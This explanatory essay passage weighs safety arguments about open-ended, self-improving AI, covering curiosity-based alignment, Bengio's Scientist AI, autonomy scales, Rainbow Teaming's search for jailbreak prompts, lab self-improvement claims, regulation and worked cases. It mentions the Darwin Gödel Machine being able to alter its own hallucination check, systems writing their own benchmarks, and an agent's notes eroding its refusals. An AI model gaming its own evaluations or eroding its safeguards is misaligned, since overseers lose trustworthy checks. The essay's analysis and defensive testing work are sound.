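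The objection that heavy constraints could stifle innovation is harder to dismiss, because a limit can block the stepping stones that lead to a useful discovery. Sheth and colleagues point out that a search with some areas closed off can still explore the rest openly. Whether the rest is enough depends on the field. Excluding toxic molecules has no effect on a search for new game levels, but it may greatly restrict a search for new drugs.

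Critics also suggest that an adaptive system could learn to regulate itself, much as Hughes and colleagues hope. But Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system's goals can change during its lifetime, so the part that regulates it may change too. In Shao and colleagues' tests, an agent's stored notes on ordinary software repair nearly halved its refusals of harmful requests. The agent adapted, but its notes contained no incentive to stay safe.

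Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, even when the artifacts are new. Under this definition, a high-stakes run without risk management is unsafe even if nothing has gone wrong yet, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also argue that no evidence collected beforehand can ever be enough, in which case the developer can never meet that burden and the system can never be deployed. A workable rule needs a standard that developers can meet, such as a maximum rate of harm for one frozen version with fixed permissions.

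### Whether curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk offered a much simpler plan when he launched his company xAI in July 2023. He said the safest AI would be maximally curious and seek the truth, because it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them. Schmidhuber has similarly argued that very intelligent AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilization, at least until they understood them. The plan is attractive because it doesn't require designers to write down moral rules, which they may get wrong, and it gives an AI at least one reason to keep people around.

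Scott Alexander answered Musk that month in a blog post, "Contra The xAI Alignment Plan". He observed that scientists find rats very interesting, but that this interest has done little to benefit the rats. Researchers have occasionally built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He argued that an AI might also learn more by dissecting some people and simulating the rest than by leaving human society alone. Alexander also doubted that developers knew how to reliably give an AI this goal or any other.

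Schmidhuber's own formula supports the objection, because it rewards an agent only while its predictions are improving. Suppose watching a peaceful town reduces an agent's prediction error by 0.1 in the first year and by 0.01 in the tenth. If cutting off the town's water supply would reduce the error by 0.2, the agent in its tenth year would receive 20 times as much reward for doing that as for watching.

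A curious AI might leave some people undisturbed for comparison, as good scientists do with some of the populations they study, but a few thousand people would be enough for that purpose. Curiosity might therefore make human extinction somewhat less likely, but it would not protect any particular person.

### Systems that answer questions without acting

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build what they called a Scientist AI instead of agents. One part generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other uses those theories to answer questions, again with probabilities. The system has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. It could also check the actions of a separate agent and block any whose probability of causing harm is above a set limit.

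Such a system could still propose problems. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. An experiment that gives a different result under each theory would provide one bit of information, enough to settle which is right, while one that gives the same result under both would provide none. A researcher could ask for the thousand most informative experiments and choose among them. In mathematics, the system might also solve the problems it proposes, because proving a theorem requires no action outside the computer.

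Somebody has to carry out the experiments on the list, and a short program could do this by sending the top one to a laboratory robot and feeding the result back to the model. The combined system would then seek information by acting in the world, even though the model itself had no goals. Whether a Scientist AI stays safe therefore depends on what people connect it to, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to add that program. The list also needs to be checked for harm, because the most informative experiment may be dangerous.

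Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in the same year that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risks to people increase as users hand over more control. Their scale of autonomy starts with models whose output has no effect on what a program does next, moves up through models that choose tools and decide when to continue, and ends with agents that write and run new code. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and only a comparison with other warning systems exposed the error.

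The scale doesn't fit open-ended systems well. The Darwin Gödel Machine ranks at the top because it writes and runs its own code, although that code runs in a sandbox. An agent that can only choose among a few approved tools ranks lower, even if one of those tools transfers money. Anyone judging a system needs to know both how much of its code it wrote and what that code can reach.

Much of the recent opposition to autonomy concerns AI that designs its own successors. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that the process speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people. John Thickstun of Cornell University is less alarmed, and notes that developers have for years used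 one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

### Open-ended search as a safety tool

Supporters of open-ended search also point out that it can find dangers. Their best example is Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that draw unsafe answers from a language model. Its main safety experiments used MAP-Elites to keep the most effective prompt for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. A language model rewrote the prompts, and a judge compared the target model's answers.

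In experiments published in 2024, more than 90 per cent of the final prompts worked against each model tested. The researchers then trained a small Llama 2 model on prompts from the search, paired with safe answers. This cut the success rate of prompts not used in the training from about 92 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Samvelyan reports that the method also helped test and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models, which Meta built into Facebook and WhatsApp.

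The unseen prompts came from the same method and the same grid, so the drop is little evidence about entirely different attacks. People fixed the grid in advance, which makes this closer to quality-diversity search than to open-ended search. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* describes Rainbow Teaming as two AI systems that evolve together, but in the original experiments the target did not change during each search. The output is a catalogue of working attacks, so it must be stored carefully.

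In 2025, Joel Lehman and colleagues argued more broadly that machine learning neglects Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty about events too unfamiliar to be given a probability. Reinforcement learning usually prepares an agent for situations like those in its training. Evolution doesn't forecast the future either, but it maintains many different forms of life at once, and some survive conditions that none had met before. A varied population of AI agents might be robust in the same way.

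The comparison with evolution also shows how much failure can come from trying many variants, since most species that ever lived are extinct. A hospital can't try 100 different control systems on patients and keep the ones whose patients survive. Designers have to filter the systems in simulation instead, which works only if they include the kinds of surprises the systems will face in use.

Those who want safety first also support such uses. Sheth and colleagues suggest a second open-ended search that looks for harmful artifacts and measures how close the main search is to them. A team could run this second search in isolation before deciding whether to deploy the main system.

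### What the two sides disagree about

One dispute is whether a system has to choose its own problems to make discoveries. Clune told Der Spiegel (2026) that open-ended algorithms work in much the same way as scientists. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes relevant evidence from METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

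*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. If both findings are right, AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the direction, which weakens the claim that progress needs full autonomy. But the findings don't show that people would choose the strange stepping stones that an open-ended search might find. Outsiders also can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report.

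The two sides also differ over whether limits can hold while a system changes. Hughes and colleagues expect people and AI to keep improving their safeguards, while Mitchell and colleagues would avoid handing over full control in the first place. Whether a limit holds depends largely on its type. A network barrier that the system can't reach works the same way as the system changes, but a judge that decides whether each new idea is harmful must remain able to assess the ideas as they change.

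People who disagree about waiting often have different victims in mind. Suppose an automated medical laboratory would save 10,000 lives a year but has a probability p of causing an accident that kills 100 million people. Suppose also that a year of safety work would halve p. The average effect of waiting a year is then:

lives saved by waiting = (p × 50 million) − 10,000

Waiting saves lives on average if p is above 1 in 5,000. A team would need about 15,000 accident-free runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below that level, and the first accident would be the disaster. Reasonable people can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

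The sum also treats all the lives as interchangeable. Delay harms patients with an untreated disease, while an accident could kill people who had no chance to object to the project. The company making the decision may gain from speed either way. Sheth and colleagues argue that developers should consult the public, since few companies can afford to run such systems. They also note that it is unclear who would be liable for behaviour that nobody designed.

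### Companies and rules at the end of 2026

Recursive is the clearest example of a company pursuing open-ended self-improvement. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that investors valued the company at $4.65 billion. Recursive aims to automate the whole scientific method, starting with AI research, but had published no concrete technical results when it launched. GV, one of its investors, writes in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the company's systems will identify their own limitations, write their own benchmarks and rewrite their own code. Four Recursive employees worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Clune.

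Recursive promises to prioritize safety throughout. Its most worrying goal is a system that writes its own benchmarks, because such a system could change how it is evaluated, as the Darwin Gödel Machine could with its check on hallucination. A separate set of tests that the system can't edit would avoid the worst of this problem.

Other new laboratories have less specific plans. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 research companies founded in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product.

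Many AI rules apply only once there is a product. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. An open-ended system that runs for years inside a laboratory could stay within that exemption. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does require large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so a well-funded company with few sales could fall outside that requirement.

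Companies have also set limits for themselves. Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before then, the company plans to monitor all its internal AI development and make its models harder to steal. In *AI #193*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's warning, in its share-listing document, that it "may imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold measures speed and applies whether people or models choose the problems.

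In September 2026, major technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* describes the accord as "morally binding". By December, OpenAI had agreed to some form of this, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out five elements he wants in legislation. Such evaluators could see an open-ended run before deployment, which product rules usually don't allow. But Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the leading laboratories have automated, so regulators may not know which runs to look at.

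### Evolving game levels

With ordinary precautions, a team can reasonably build a system that invents video game levels and trains simulated players on them. If the system runs in a sandbox with a cap on computing, the worst likely result is a large computing bill and unplayable levels. Hughes and colleagues would consider it a useful experiment. Sheth and colleagues accept freer exploration in games, and even someone who wants to keep AI from acting on its own goals would have little reason to worry about simulated players.

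Deployment needs more thought if the search learns from real people. If the search is rewarded for every minute that players spend on a level, it may produce levels that they find hard to stop playing. The team could avoid this by leaving play time out of the reward and having people test each batch before release. The team should also decide in advance what it wants to keep from the search. If the aim is to train an agent that will later control a robot, approving the levels does not show how the agent will behave in a factory.

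### Proposing theorems in a proof checker

A system that proposes conjectures and proves them can choose its own problems without acting outside a sandbox, so it fits within Bengio and colleagues' plan. It may also be very productive. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The machine-checked proof was originally 17.4 million lines of code, and Anthropic used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. A person reading 2,000 lines a week would need 38 weeks to finish the shorter version and about 167 years to finish the original. Specialists still need to confirm that the code states the right theorem.

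For this system, publishing counts as deployment, and the proof checker can't judge the consequences. At the start of December 2026, Mowshowitz reported that American security agencies had issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz did not yet know exactly what had happened.

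A sensible team would let the search run but hold back results that might weaken encryption until cryptographers have read them. Waiting a few weeks for a theorem rarely hurts anyone, whereas publishing a way to break encryption could expose bank accounts and medical records before anyone has time to replace the vulnerable software. The team would also have to protect the unpublished results, because thieves would want them.

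### Running a laboratory

Deciding whether to build and deploy a system is hardest when it would design biological experiments and control the equipment that performs them. Patients may die if deployment is delayed, but a mistake may harm people outside the building. Curiosity does not make the system safe, because an unknown pathogen can be as informative as a new vaccine. Sheth and colleagues would stop the system from taking actions whose worst results nobody can foresee, and use realistic simulations where possible.

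The team can separate choosing problems from acting on them. The system could propose any experiment, while a fixed controller that it cannot alter allows only approved materials and procedures. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 experiments a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, so one person can review 96 in eight hours. If 940 of the experiments follow procedures the team has already approved, only the other 60 need individual review, which takes five hours. The system keeps most of its speed because only the unfamiliar experiments wait for review.

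Individually harmless steps can together make a dangerous product, so the reviewer has to look at the whole sequence and at what is already in the freezer. Before giving the system access to the equipment, the team could use a method like Rainbow Teaming to search for sequences that get past the controller, in simulation and with people watching.

An outside supplier can add a check that neither the system nor an impatient manager controls. Mowshowitz lists a new California mandate on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. If such a rule makes suppliers screen what they sell, it can stop a dangerous design from being made. A laboratory that makes its own DNA would avoid this check, so its synthesis machine needs an equivalent one that the AI can't change. The team has a good case for letting the system propose experiments, but a poor case for letting it perform unfamiliar ones by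 itself until these checks have been tested on a frozen version of the system.
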